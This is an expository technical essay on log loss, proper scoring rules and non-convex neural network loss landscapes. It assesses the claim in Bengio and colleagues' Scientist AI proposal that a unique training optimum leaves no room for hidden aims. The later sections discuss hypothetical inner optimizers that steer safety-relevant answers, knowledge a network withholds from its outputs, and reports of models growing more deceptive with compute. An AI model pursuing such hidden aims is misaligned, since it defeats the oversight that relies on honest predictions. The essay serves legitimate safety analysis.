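# Convex log loss and non-convex neural networks: what a single best prediction implies about where training ends

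## Log loss as a function of the predicted probabilities

A probabilistic predictor answers a question by giving a probability to each possible answer. For example, a weather service might put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, and a language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The predictor's probabilities for one question are its predictive distribution. A scoring rule is a formula that grades this distribution with a number once the true answer is known. Developers train most language models on log loss, a scoring rule equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. With the natural logarithm, whose unit is the nat, the loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.693 when it is one half, and infinite when it is zero.

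Scoring rules are older than machine learning. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates their development into a general method to the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology. The problem then was how to pay human forecasters so that they would report what they believed.

Training changes a neural network's probabilities indirectly, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that govern its computation. Output space is the set of all possible predictive distributions, one for each question, regardless of what produces them. Parameter space is the set of all possible settings of the weights, and the parameterization is the map from parameter space to output space. Average log loss has a single lowest point in output space and no other points where optimization could get stuck, but it can have local minima in parameter space.

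The shape of log loss matters for AI safety because some researchers infer from its single optimum that a fully trained predictor has no room for hidden aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want each question to have one valid probability, arguing that several equally correct answers "could let hidden agentic processes manipulate outcomes".

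### Entropy plus divergence

Take one question with n possible answers. Write p = (p₁, …, pₙ) for their true probabilities and q = (q₁, …, qₙ) for the predicted ones. Answer i turns out true with probability pᵢ and then costs −ln qᵢ, so the expected log loss is

L(q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ.

Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

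The first part, H(p), is the Shannon entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, is the only part that depends on the predicted distribution q.

The divergence is never negative. For every positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiplying by pᵢ and summing over the answers that can occur gives

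−KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because those pᵢ sum to 1 and those qᵢ sum to at most 1. Equality throughout requires qᵢ = pᵢ for every answer that can occur, which leaves no probability for the others. So the lowest possible expected loss is H(p), and only q = p attains it. A predictor's excess loss is its expected loss minus this minimum. For a single question, the excess loss equals KL(p‖q).

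Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (technical report 2005, journal article 2007), Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximize, so their logarithmic score is ln qᵢ without the minus sign. They call a rule proper if no forecast has a higher expected reward than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The expected loss of any proper rule splits into two parts in the same way. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines the rule's entropy as the expected loss when the forecast is the true distribution, and its divergence as the extra expected loss of a different forecast.

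Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. Suppose the true probabilities are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the score is the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer, which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score. Reporting p gives an expected score of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, while putting all the probability on the first answer gives 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration and is not even proper. Their zero-one score is 1 when the answer with the highest predicted probability comes true and 0 otherwise. Reporting p then gives an expected score of 0.70, but so does every other forecast that ranks the first answer highest, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Log loss and other strictly proper rules have a single optimum, which would be lost if training scored a predictor only on how often its top guess is right.

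### Why every other point lies on a slope

A function with a unique lowest point can still be hard to minimize if it has other local minima or saddles. A local minimum is a point that no small change improves, though a distant point may be better. A saddle is a point of zero slope from which some directions lead down and others up. In output space, log loss has no saddles, and its only local minimum is the global one.

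The usual way to show this is through convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The first derivative of L with respect to qᵢ is −pᵢ/qᵢ and the second is pᵢ/qᵢ². Mixed second derivatives are zero because each term of the sum contains only one qᵢ. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, is therefore diag(pᵢ/qᵢ²). The curvature in any direction v is Σ pᵢvᵢ²/qᵢ², which cannot be negative. The set of predictive distributions is also convex, since an average of two distributions is a distribution, so L is convex. If every answer has a positive true probability, the curvature is positive in every direction and L is strictly convex.

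When some answers have probability zero under p, the loss can be flat in some directions. For p = (1, 0, 0), the loss is −ln q₁, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability, 1 − q₁, is split between the second and third answers. The minimum is still unique, because it occurs at q₁ = 1, where q₂ and q₃ must both be 0.

Convexity turns into a guarantee about moving towards the truth. Start from any q other than p and go a fraction t of the straight way to p, arriving at q_t = (1 − t)q + tp. The excess loss at p is zero, so convexity gives

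KL(p‖q_t) ≤ (1 − t) KL(p‖q).

A step that covers a tenth of the distance removes at least a tenth of the excess loss. Every point except p therefore has better points arbitrarily close to it, and none of them can be a local minimum. Saddles drop out too. At the start of the path the loss changes at the rate −Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/qᵢ, which is negative unless q = p, so the slope is never zero anywhere else. (If q gives zero probability to an answer that can occur, its loss is infinite, and any step towards p makes it finite.)

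Here are some predictors for the same p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1):

| Predicted distribution | Expected log loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.099 | 0.297 |
| Halfway from uniform to p: (0.517, 0.267, 0.217) | 0.880 | 0.078 |
| p itself: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.802 | 0 |
| Overconfident: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.396 | 0.594 |

Moving halfway to p removes nearly three quarters of the excess loss, well above the half that convexity guarantees, because the slope is steepest at the start and falls to zero at p. The overconfident predictor gives the most likely outcome the highest probability but still does worse than the uniform predictor, because its loss is ln 100, about 4.6 nats, on three occasions in ten. The honest predictor's loss of 0.802 is the entropy of p, which more training cannot reduce. A raw loss figure is therefore hard to interpret on its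 own, since calculating the excess requires the entropy, and nobody knows the exact entropy of natural language.

### Many questions, and the ones that never come up

Real predictors face many questions. Write w(x) for the frequency of question x in training, and p_x and q_x for the true and predicted distributions of its answers. The expected log loss over all questions is the weighted average

L = Σ w(x) [H(p_x) + KL(p_x‖q_x)].

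An average of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, so the average log loss over all questions is convex in the predicted probabilities. Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012), in *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses*, note that when the predictor is unrestricted, minimizing this average is the same as minimizing the loss on each question separately. In output space, one can correct the answer to one question without changing any other, but a network uses the same weights for every question, so correcting one answer can change the others.

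When w(x) = 0, the question x never occurs in training and the loss is flat in q_x, so every choice of q_x is equally optimal. The optimum is therefore unique only on questions to which the training distribution gives weight. Something other than the loss must determine the predictor's answers to the rest. If a question is rare but does occur, the optimum still requires exactly the right answer to it, though a wrong answer adds to the loss only in proportion to w(x).

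In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that a conditional probability is a ratio, which becomes zero over zero when the condition has probability zero. Any prediction then satisfies the training objective. They think this leaves room for hidden influence, and propose keeping inconsistent questions away from the system. That remedy covers questions with no right answer, but not those that have a right answer and are missing from training, which seem likely to be far more numerous.

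*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same group, makes the stronger requirement that the training objective be zero if and only if the predictor matches its target on every query in a fixed family. Average log loss, minus its entropy term, meets that requirement only if every query in the family has positive weight. The family is countable, so such weights exist in principle, but the requirement doesn't settle whether an actual training set supplies them.

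The derivation works for any p. When training on a finite dataset, p is given by the observed frequencies, so the average loss is lowest when q_x equals the observed frequencies of the answers to x. If a long passage of text occurs once, the observed frequency of its continuation is 1, and the unconstrained optimum predicts that continuation with certainty. Such a predictor has merely memorized its data, which is undesirable. The expected loss on new questions from the same source is instead lowest when q_x equals the source's frequencies. Bengio and his co-authors use a different target, the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from the dataset and a prior (the probabilities held before seeing any data). In each case the optimum is unique for every x with positive weight, but that does not mean the target is a good one.

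### Logits

Networks do not usually output probabilities as such. The last layer produces one unrestricted real number per answer, a logit zᵢ, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by qᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). This guarantees positive numbers that sum to 1. In terms of logits the expected loss is

L(z) = ln Σ exp(zⱼ) − Σ pᵢzᵢ.

The gradient of the log loss with respect to the logits is q − p, the predicted probabilities minus the true ones. The Hessian is diag(q) − qqᵀ, so the curvature in a direction v is the variance of an entry of v drawn with probabilities q. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is also convex in the logits.

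The variance is zero, however, when all entries of v are equal. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so the minimum is a line of logit settings that all give the same q. This redundancy is harmless, and fixing one logit at zero removes it.

A second difference, which matters more in practice, is that softmax never returns exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is certain, and let d be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−d)), which is 0.693 at d = 0, 0.0067 at d = 5 and about 0.00005 at d = 10. It approaches 0 only as d goes to infinity, so no finite setting minimizes it. Bengio, Richardson and their co-authors define the predictors they train as giving probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but allow the target to contain zeros and ones (for proven theorems, say), which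 training can approach only as a limit. Such targets are normal for a network trained on passages that each occur once.

### One minimum without convexity

Convexity and having a single optimum are different properties, and neither implies the other. The loss over many questions is convex, but it has infinitely many optima if any question has frequency zero. A function can also have a single minimum, with no other local minima, without being convex.

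The spherical score described by Gneiting and Raftery is strictly proper, but the corresponding loss is not convex in the predicted probabilities. The reward is qᵢ divided by the square root of Σ qⱼ², where qᵢ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and the loss is minus the reward. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is certainly yes, predicted probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for yes give losses of 0, −0.316 and −0.707. If the loss were convex, the middle value could be no higher than the average of the outer two, which is −0.354, but it is higher. The loss still falls steadily as the predicted probability of yes rises from 0 to 1.

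That is no accident, and the reason needs only propriety. Write L(p, q) for the expected loss of prediction q when the truth is p, and let r = (1 − a)q + ap be a point strictly between q and p. Because the rule is proper, r is a best prediction when r is the truth, so L(r, r) ≤ L(r, q). Expected loss is linear in the true distribution, which turns this into

(1 − a)L(q, r) + aL(p, r) ≤ (1 − a)L(q, q) + aL(p, q).

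By propriety again, L(q, q) ≤ L(q, r). If these losses are finite, combining the inequalities gives L(p, r) ≤ L(p, q), and the inequality is strict if the rule is strictly proper. Moving the prediction straight towards the truth therefore lowers the expected loss under every strictly proper rule, convex or not.

Log loss is convex in the prediction q when the truth is held fixed, but not every strictly proper loss is. The spherical score, for example, is strictly proper but not convex in q. A theorem in Gneiting and Raftery ties strict propriety to a strictly convex function G, but G(p) is the expected reward of an honest forecaster as the truth p varies, so its convexity does not imply that the loss is convex in q.

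Convexity also depends on the coordinates. Reid and colleagues separate the loss from the link, an invertible function that re-expresses a distribution in other numbers and is "essentially just a parametrisation". They show that, under smoothness conditions, a suitable link makes any non-convex proper loss convex. For log loss, their method produces the link ln(qᵢ/qₙ), which gives the logits with the last one fixed at zero. A poorly matched link can also make a convex loss non-convex. For example, if a yes-or-no question is scored with squared error and the true probability of yes is 0.7, the excess is (s(z) − 0.7)², where z is the difference of the two logits and s(z) is the predicted probability of yes. This curve levels off at 0.49 on the far left and 0.09 on the far right, which no convex curve can do, but it still has a single minimum, at z = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. *Composite Binary Losses*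 (2009) shows more generally that, for questions with two answers, the expected loss of a proper rule is quasi-convex under any invertible and differentiable link, which means that the points below any given level are always in one piece. Williamson, Vernet and Reid consider quasi-convexity for questions with more than two answers in *Composite Multiclass Losses*.

The lack of convexity mostly slows minimization. At z = −10, the squared-error curve has a slope of about 0.00006, so a method that follows the slope barely moves, although the prediction is badly wrong. Log loss has a slope of 0.7 at the same point.

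More generally, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse cannot create a local minimum, because it keeps neighbouring points together and does not change their losses. If a network's loss has local minima as a function of its weights, this must be because the parameterization is not such a change of coordinates. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and some outputs cannot be produced by any setting.

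### Identical outputs, identical loss

Expected log loss depends only on w, p and q, not on anything else about the predictor. For the question with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a printed table that lists those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.802. A human forecaster who would gladly mislead her client, but reports the same probabilities because she has worked out that honesty serves her better this year, has the same expected loss.

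In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as a function from queries to probabilities, with no memory from one query to the next. Two networks that compute the same function by different means therefore count as the same Predictor, and the uniqueness requirement applies to the function. They acknowledge some of what this leaves out. Their accuracy argument does not rule out a network with knowledge in its hidden layers that never appears in its answers. They also remain concerned about an inner optimizer, a process inside the weights that searches for ways to reach some goal. It could give coherent explanations in general while steering the answers that matter for safety.

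Starting from the optimum, if such a process changes the answer to any question x of positive frequency, it raises the expected loss by w(x) times the divergence it introduces. The loss stays at its minimum if the process changes only answers to questions of frequency zero, or if it is present in the weights but changes no answers.

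## How a neural network turns a convex loss into a non-convex one

Since a network's weights affect the loss only through the logits, the function that training minimizes is a composition,

L(θ) = ℓ(μ(θ)),

where θ stands for all the weights, μ for the parameterization and ℓ for the expected log loss as a function of the logits. The loss ℓ is convex. If μ is linear, L is convex as well, because a linear map turns straight lines into straight lines. Logistic regression, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, is the standard example. A neural network instead multiplies weights from successive layers and applies non-linear functions in between. A straight line in parameter space then becomes a curve in the space of logits, and convexity constrains the loss only along straight lines.

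### Two ways for a gradient to vanish

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

∇L(θ) = J(θ)ᵀe(θ).

Here e(θ) lists the network's errors. The entry for each question and answer is the predicted probability minus the true one, multiplied by the question's frequency. J(θ) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each weight.

This gradient is zero if all the errors are zero, and the predictor is then optimal on every question of positive frequency. It is also zero if some errors remain but Jᵀ cancels them, so that no small change to the weights moves the logits in a direction that lowers the loss to first order. In output space, the gradient of log loss is zero only at the optimum, so every saddle and every bad (non-global) local minimum of a network's loss comes from such a cancellation.

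The curvature splits in a similar way. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, derive a general formula for it, which in the case of log loss reads

∇²L = JᵀHJ + Σ eᵢ∇²zᵢ,

where H is the Hessian of the loss in the logits and zᵢ is the i-th logit. The term JᵀHJ comes from the convex loss and is never negative in any direction. The sum comes from the bending of the parameterization and can have either sign. Each of its terms carries an error as a factor, so all negative curvature disappears where the errors do.

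### Two weights in a row

In a simple example, a network predicts the answer to one yes-or-no question whose true probability of yes is 0.8, and its logit is the product of two weights, z = ab. The loss is ln(1 + exp(ab)) − 0.8ab. If s(z) is the predicted probability of yes, the derivative of the loss is b(s(ab) − 0.8) with respect to a and a(s(ab) − 0.8) with respect to b.

At a = b = 0 both derivatives of the loss are zero, although the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693 nats, above the minimum of 0.500. The error is −0.3, but it is multiplied by a Jacobian of zero, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. The point is a saddle because the loss falls when both weights move by the same amount (curvature −0.3) and rises when they move by equal and opposite amounts (curvature +0.3).

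The optimum requires ab = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The pairs that satisfy this form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and they all give the same predictor. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. In the limit of very small steps, it leaves a² − b² unchanged, so the starting point determines which optimal pair it reaches. Starting at (0.1, 0.1) leads to about (1.18, 1.18), and starting at (2, 0) leads to about (2.11, 0.66). Gradient descent ends at the saddle only if it starts on the line a = −b, and even a tiny disturbance moves it off that line.

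The loss is therefore non-convex, and the final weights depend on the initial weights, but the final predictor almost never does. Researchers use the term path dependence for the degree to which a trained predictor depends on the initial weights, the order of the data and random noise, as well as on the objective. This network's predictions have practically no path dependence, although its weights have a great deal.

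### A local minimum with one weight

Now suppose the network has a single weight θ and outputs the logit z = θ³ − 3θ. Let the target logit be 3, so that the true probability of yes is 0.953. As θ increases, the logit rises to 2 at θ = −1, falls to −2 at θ = 1, and then rises without limit. The logit takes every real value, so the network can express the optimal predictor, at θ ≈ 2.10.

| θ | Logit | Predicted probability of yes | Excess loss (nats) | Kind of point |
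|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.031 | Local minimum |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 1.841 | Local maximum |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.031 | Ordinary slope |
| 2.10 | 3 | 0.953 | 0 | Global minimum |

For logits below 3, the loss falls as the logit rises. The logit has a local maximum below 3 at θ = −1, so the loss has a local minimum there. Gradient descent with small steps ends at θ = −1 if it starts below θ = 1 and at the optimum if it starts above, so its final predictor depends on the start. To get from θ = −1 to the optimum, an optimizer would have to cross or jump over a point where the excess loss is about sixty times as high as at θ = −1.

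The rows for θ = 2 and θ = −1 give exactly the same predictor. Training stops at θ = −1, but at θ = 2 the logit changes nine times as fast as the weight, and training continues to 2.10. Whether training stops at a predictor can therefore depend on the weights that produce it as well as on its outputs.

### Pure and spurious critical points

In *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) call the set of functions that a network can express its functional space. They call a critical point of L pure if the function it produces is also a critical point of the loss over the functional space. Otherwise it is spurious, an artefact of the parameterization. If the Jacobian at a critical point has the highest rank that the functional space allows, changing the weights can move the function in every available direction, so the critical point is pure.

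In both worked examples, the functional space is the whole line of logits, where the only critical point is the optimum. The saddle at a = b = 0 and the points θ = −1 and θ = 1 are therefore all spurious. At a pure critical point, the gradient is zero for every setting of the weights that produces the same function. At a spurious one, the gradient may be non-zero for other weights that produce the same function. For example, (2, 0) gives the same product ab as (0, 0), and θ = 2 gives the same value of the cubic as θ = −1, but the gradient is non-zero at both (2, 0) and θ = 2.

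Trager and colleagues prove most of their results for linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix per layer and apply no non-linear function. Such a network computes only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights, and the product ab is the smallest case. They show that for any smooth convex loss, a bad local minimum of a linear network must be pure. At a spurious critical point, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can keep the product of the matrices the same but make the gradient non-zero. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) leaves the product at zero but makes the derivative with respect to b non-zero. The loss is the same at both points and can decrease from the second, so the first is not a local minimum.

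The only possible source of bad minima is then the shape of the functional space. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can express every linear map. That set is convex, so there are no bad minima. With a narrower layer of width r, the network can express only matrices of rank at most r. This set is not convex; for example, the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that squared error still produces no bad minima with one hidden layer, and Kawaguchi proved the same for deeper networks in 2016.

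Trager and colleagues show that this is a special property of squared error in its standard form. They took the 3 × 3 matrices of rank at most one and measured squared distance to a random target after a random linear change of coordinates. The loss had more than one local minimum in 1,403 of 2,000 trials, and four in 33 of them. They warn that the experiment is rudimentary and relies on numerical methods, but a result that fails in 70 per cent of random variations can hardly be general. Log loss is smooth and convex in the logits but not quadratic in them, so the guarantee for narrow linear networks doesn't extend to it.

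Spurious critical points are not always saddles. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Kohn, Merkh and colleagues, 2022) studies linear networks in which each layer slides one short list of weights, called a filter, along its input. Applying two filters one after the other amounts to multiplying two polynomials whose coefficients are the filters' entries. With filters of sizes 2 and 3, the network multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Every real cubic factors this way, so the functional space is an entire vector space and a convex loss has no bad minima on it.

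They set the target to (x + y)(x² + 0.1y²) and measured the sum of squared differences between coefficients. As a function of the weights, this loss has a bad local minimum where the linear factor is about x + 0.058y and the quadratic factor is about x² + 0.942xy + 0.051y². The loss is 0.0094 there and 0 at the optimum. The two filters share the factor x + 0.058y. This fits a theorem in the same paper that if the filters advance one position at a time and the loss is smooth and convex, every critical point is either a global minimum or has two filters with a common factor.

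In a fully connected linear network, the weights could move gradually to a better setting without changing the function. In this convolutional network they can't, because a polynomial has only finitely many factorizations, apart from scaling one factor up and the other down. The same cubic has another factorization, with x + 0.884y in one filter and the square of x + 0.058y in the other, where the gradient is not zero. But that setting is some distance away, as θ = 2 is from θ = −1. The defect in the θ example, which may look contrived, therefore also occurs in a simple convolutional network.

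Small architectural details can remove spurious critical points, which are created by the network's parametrization. In *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks*, Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues (2024) consider networks whose filters move more than one position at a time in every layer where this affects which functions the network can compute. With squared error and generic data, all critical points of these networks are pure (not spurious), except possibly those where the network computes the zero function.

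### When a parameterization creates new minima

The product ab has a spurious saddle and the cubic has a spurious minimum. Levin and colleagues trace the difference to whether the parameterization is open at the point. A map is open at a point if it sends every neighbourhood of the point to a neighbourhood of its image, so that small changes to the weights can reach every expressible function close to the current one. They prove that a parameterization is open at a point exactly when no continuous loss gains a new local minimum there. If it is not open, some smooth loss has a local minimum at those weights even though the corresponding function is not a local minimum over the functional space.

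Near a = b = 0, the product ab takes every small value, positive and negative, so the map is open and no loss has a bad minimum there. Near θ = −1, the cubic takes values just below 2 but never above it, so the map is not open, and a loss that is lower for logits above 2 has a bad minimum at θ = −1.

Avoiding any new critical points is much harder than avoiding new local minima. The map θ³ is open at zero, but its derivative there is zero, so gradient descent can stall at a point that is not a local minimum. Global minima do not cause this problem, because weights are globally optimal exactly when they produce the best function the network can express.

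The choice of parameterization can decide whether an algorithm succeeds on a practical problem. Levin and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Gradient descent got stuck when the researchers wrote the matrix as a standard singular value decomposition (two orthogonal factors with a diagonal matrix between them), but not when they replaced the diagonal matrix with a full symmetric one. Only the modified parameterization is open throughout the region the algorithm explored.

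Neural networks fail this criterion. In *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018), Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender study networks of fixed size with any of the usual activation functions, the non-linear functions that neurons apply to their inputs. They find functions that get arbitrarily close to zero everywhere but require ever larger weights as they do. The zero function doesn't need large weights, so two networks can give almost the same outputs while their weights are far apart. Levin and colleagues conclude from this that the parameterization is not open for any neural network in practical use.

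That makes new local minima possible for some loss at some weight setting. It doesn't show that log loss on a real dataset has such minima, or that training would reach one.

### Predictors that a network cannot average

The other problem is the set of functions the network can express. Because the loss is convex, the average of two predictors has an expected loss no higher than the average of their losses. This helps an optimizer only if the network can express the average predictor.

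Kohn, Merkh and their co-authors give the example of a network with two filters of size 2, which often cannot express the average of two functions that it can express. The network receives three numbers and returns Ax₁ + Bx₂ + Cx₃, where A, B and C are the coefficients of a product of two linear polynomials. Such a product has real roots, so B² ≥ 4AC. The network can therefore return x₁, with coefficients (1, 0, 0), and x₃, with coefficients (0, 0, 1), but not their average, because the coefficients (0.5, 0, 0.5) give B² = 0 and 4AC = 1.

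Suppose the target is x₁ + x₃, and the three inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. The expected squared error is then the sum of squared differences between the predictor's coefficients and the target's. The network cannot express the target. The best functions it can express are x₁ and x₃, each with an error of 1. Their average would have an error of 0.5, but the network cannot express that either. The loss is strictly convex over all linear functions and has one optimum there, but it has two optima over the functions the network can express, and these respond to different inputs. Inferring a single trained predictor from the single optimum of a convex loss therefore requires assuming that the network can express that optimum.

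Petersen and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. For a network of fixed size with at least one hidden layer, the set of expressible functions can be convex only if the activation function is a polynomial, and none of the common activation functions are. A convex set of expressible functions could contain no more linearly independent functions than the network has weights. But the same architecture can also express any function obtained by shifting a network's input, and unless the activation is a polynomial, these shifts produce infinitely many linearly independent functions.

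For several common activation functions, including the sigmoid s and the ReLU (which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise), the set is not even nearly convex. If one adds every function within a fixed distance of an expressible one, the enlarged set is still not convex, however large the distance. Near-convexity might have been enough in practice, since nobody trains a network to the exact optimum.

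These theorems concern a network's raw outputs, which for a classifier are the logits. Averaging two of a classifier's probability functions can also give a function that the network can't represent. For example, a single neuron with logit wx + c can give the probabilities s(x) and 0.5. Their average approaches 0.25 for very negative x and 0.75 for very positive x, whereas s(wx + c) approaches 0 in one direction and 1 in the other unless w is zero.

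The set of functions that a network of fixed size can represent can also lack some of its limits. Petersen and colleagues show that, for common activation functions, such a network can approximate some targets with arbitrarily small average error but never match them exactly. The weights then grow without bound as the error shrinks toward zero, much as logits do when the right answer is certain.

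On a finite training set, the loss depends only on the list of the network's outputs on the training questions. Trager and colleagues apply their distinction to this list as well, and they expect a network with far more weights than examples to be able to produce any list. The set of possible lists is then convex, so every critical point that is not a global minimum is spurious, and only the parameterization can cause bad minima. With fewer weights than examples, both the shape of the set and the parameterization can cause them.

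### Training problems with bad minima

Even a single neuron, with no hidden layer, can have many bad local minima on a suitably chosen finite dataset. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) cites Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) for this result and adds that when the input has many dimensions, a random start can be overwhelmingly likely to lead to one of these minima.

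Even with one weight w and two examples, the loss of a neuron with output s(wx) can have two minima. Let the inputs be 1 and 0.1, the target outputs 0.5 and 0.731, and the loss the sum of the squared errors. The error on the first example is zero at w = 0, and the error on the second is zero at about w = 10. The loss has a global minimum of 0.053 near w = 0.09 and a local minimum of 0.250 near w = 10, and between them it rises only to about 0.255, near w = 5.3. At w = 10 the squared error on the first example is large but has levelled off, so that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

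Log loss removes the bad minimum in this case. The logit wx is linear in w, so the loss is convex in w, and its only minimum is near w = 0.09. With a hidden layer, the logits are no longer linear in the weights, so log loss can be non-convex in the weights and have bad minima.

Safran and Shamir show that bad local minima can also occur without an awkward dataset or an unsuitable network. Their network adds up the outputs of k neurons, each of which applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the targets come from a network of the same form whose weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The loss is the expected squared error over the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error, and copying the target network's weights brings the loss to zero. They prove that bad local minima still exist for every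 k from 6 to 20. Their title calls these minima "spurious" only in the sense that they are not global, while Trager and colleagues use the word differently.

The proof relies on a computer. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from random starts until the gradient almost vanished, and kept the points where the loss was clearly above zero and curved upwards in every direction. They then used arithmetic with guaranteed precision and a bound on the third derivatives to show that a true local minimum lay less than 0.000002 from each point. The result extends to inputs of any higher dimension and, when the dimension is high enough, to nearly all randomly drawn target networks.

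Gradient descent can get stuck in these minima. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times for each combination of trained and target network sizes up to 20 neurons. With fewer than six neurons, every run seemed to reach a global minimum. In larger networks many runs got stuck, and the proportion grew with size, apparently towards 1. Giving the trained network one more neuron than the target made bad minima much rarer, though they provably still exist for several sizes. With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck. These results are encouraging for networks with spare capacity, which other theorems address, but experiments on networks of up to 20 neurons don't prove that gradient descent always avoids bad minima.

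Log loss does not always prevent this either, even with unlimited data and a model of exactly the right form. Suppose a quantity is drawn with equal probability from one of three Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −5, 5 and 100. The predictor is given all of this except the three centres, which it has to learn. For a continuous quantity, log loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability density, and its expectation is lowest when the learned centres match the true ones.

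Now suppose one learned centre is at 0 and the other two are at 100. Moving the centre at 0 towards 5 improves the fit to the data around 5, but worsens the fit to the data around −5 by more, since the loss grows with the square of the distance. Moving one of the centres away from 100 worsens the fit there, and doesn't noticeably improve the fit elsewhere until it has moved about 90 units. No small change helps, so there is a local minimum at these values or extremely close to them.

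Two thirds of the data lie around −5 and 5, and their average loss is 12.5 nats higher than under the true centres. The average loss on the remaining third is ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) lower, because two of the three components now cover it. Over all the data, the average excess loss is about 8.1 nats. Moving the pair of true centres further apart, and the third further away from both, can make this excess arbitrarily large.

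The local minimum exists because the set of densities the model can express is not convex. Since the loss is convex, the average of the stuck density and the true one would have at most half the stuck density's excess loss. But the model has only three centres, so it cannot express that average, which has four distinct centres, at −5, 0, 5 and 100. More data would not remove the minimum, because the calculation already uses the exact expected loss. The parameterization is not the cause either, since neighbouring densities of this form always have neighbouring centres, up to their order.

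## The case that a unique optimum leaves no room for hidden aims

Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, argues that a training objective with a single optimum can help keep hidden aims out of a predictor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the data. Its inference machine, a neural network, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y. The correct probability comes from the Bayesian posterior, which averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that theory.

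### One correct probability per question

The 2025 paper defines an agentic, or goal-directed, system as one that prefers one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained on log likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) has no such preference, but that a classifier trained to count one class twice as heavily as another does. For example, if the true probability of yes is 0.5 and training counts every yes twice, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of two thirds. The weighted loss is still convex and has a single optimum, so a unique optimum excludes a preference only if it is at the true probability.

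Suppose the optimum is the posterior. The predictor can affect the world only through its answers. If two answers to a question satisfied the objective equally well, a process inside the network could choose between them based on their effects, and training would not penalize it. But if only one answer satisfies the objective, giving any other increases the loss, so a network at the optimum has no room to choose answers for their effects.

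Bengio and his co-authors think that ordinary training leaves such choices open. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and have the same prior probability, but one gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain action causes harm and the other gives 1 per cent. The posterior probability of harm is then 45.5 per cent. If the data never test the point on which the theories differ, a learner that only has to fit the data can adopt either one without increasing its loss. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends on replacing the usual target with the posterior, which gives a definite answer even to questions that never occur in the data.

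They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power. The world model can generate as many synthetic training examples as the developers have the compute for, and a formula measures how closely the network matches its target on them, so compute limits the network's accuracy rather than the supply of data. They contrast this with experiments in which language models became more prone to deception as training compute grew.

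Their exception is the contradictory question, for which every answer satisfies the objective, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. Such questions are hard to exclude because another of their safeguards can produce them. To stop the predictor from influencing events through its answers, they suggest asking what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. If this hypothetical conflicts with the training data, it has zero probability, and every answer again satisfies the objective. They also propose using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing an answer could do harm.

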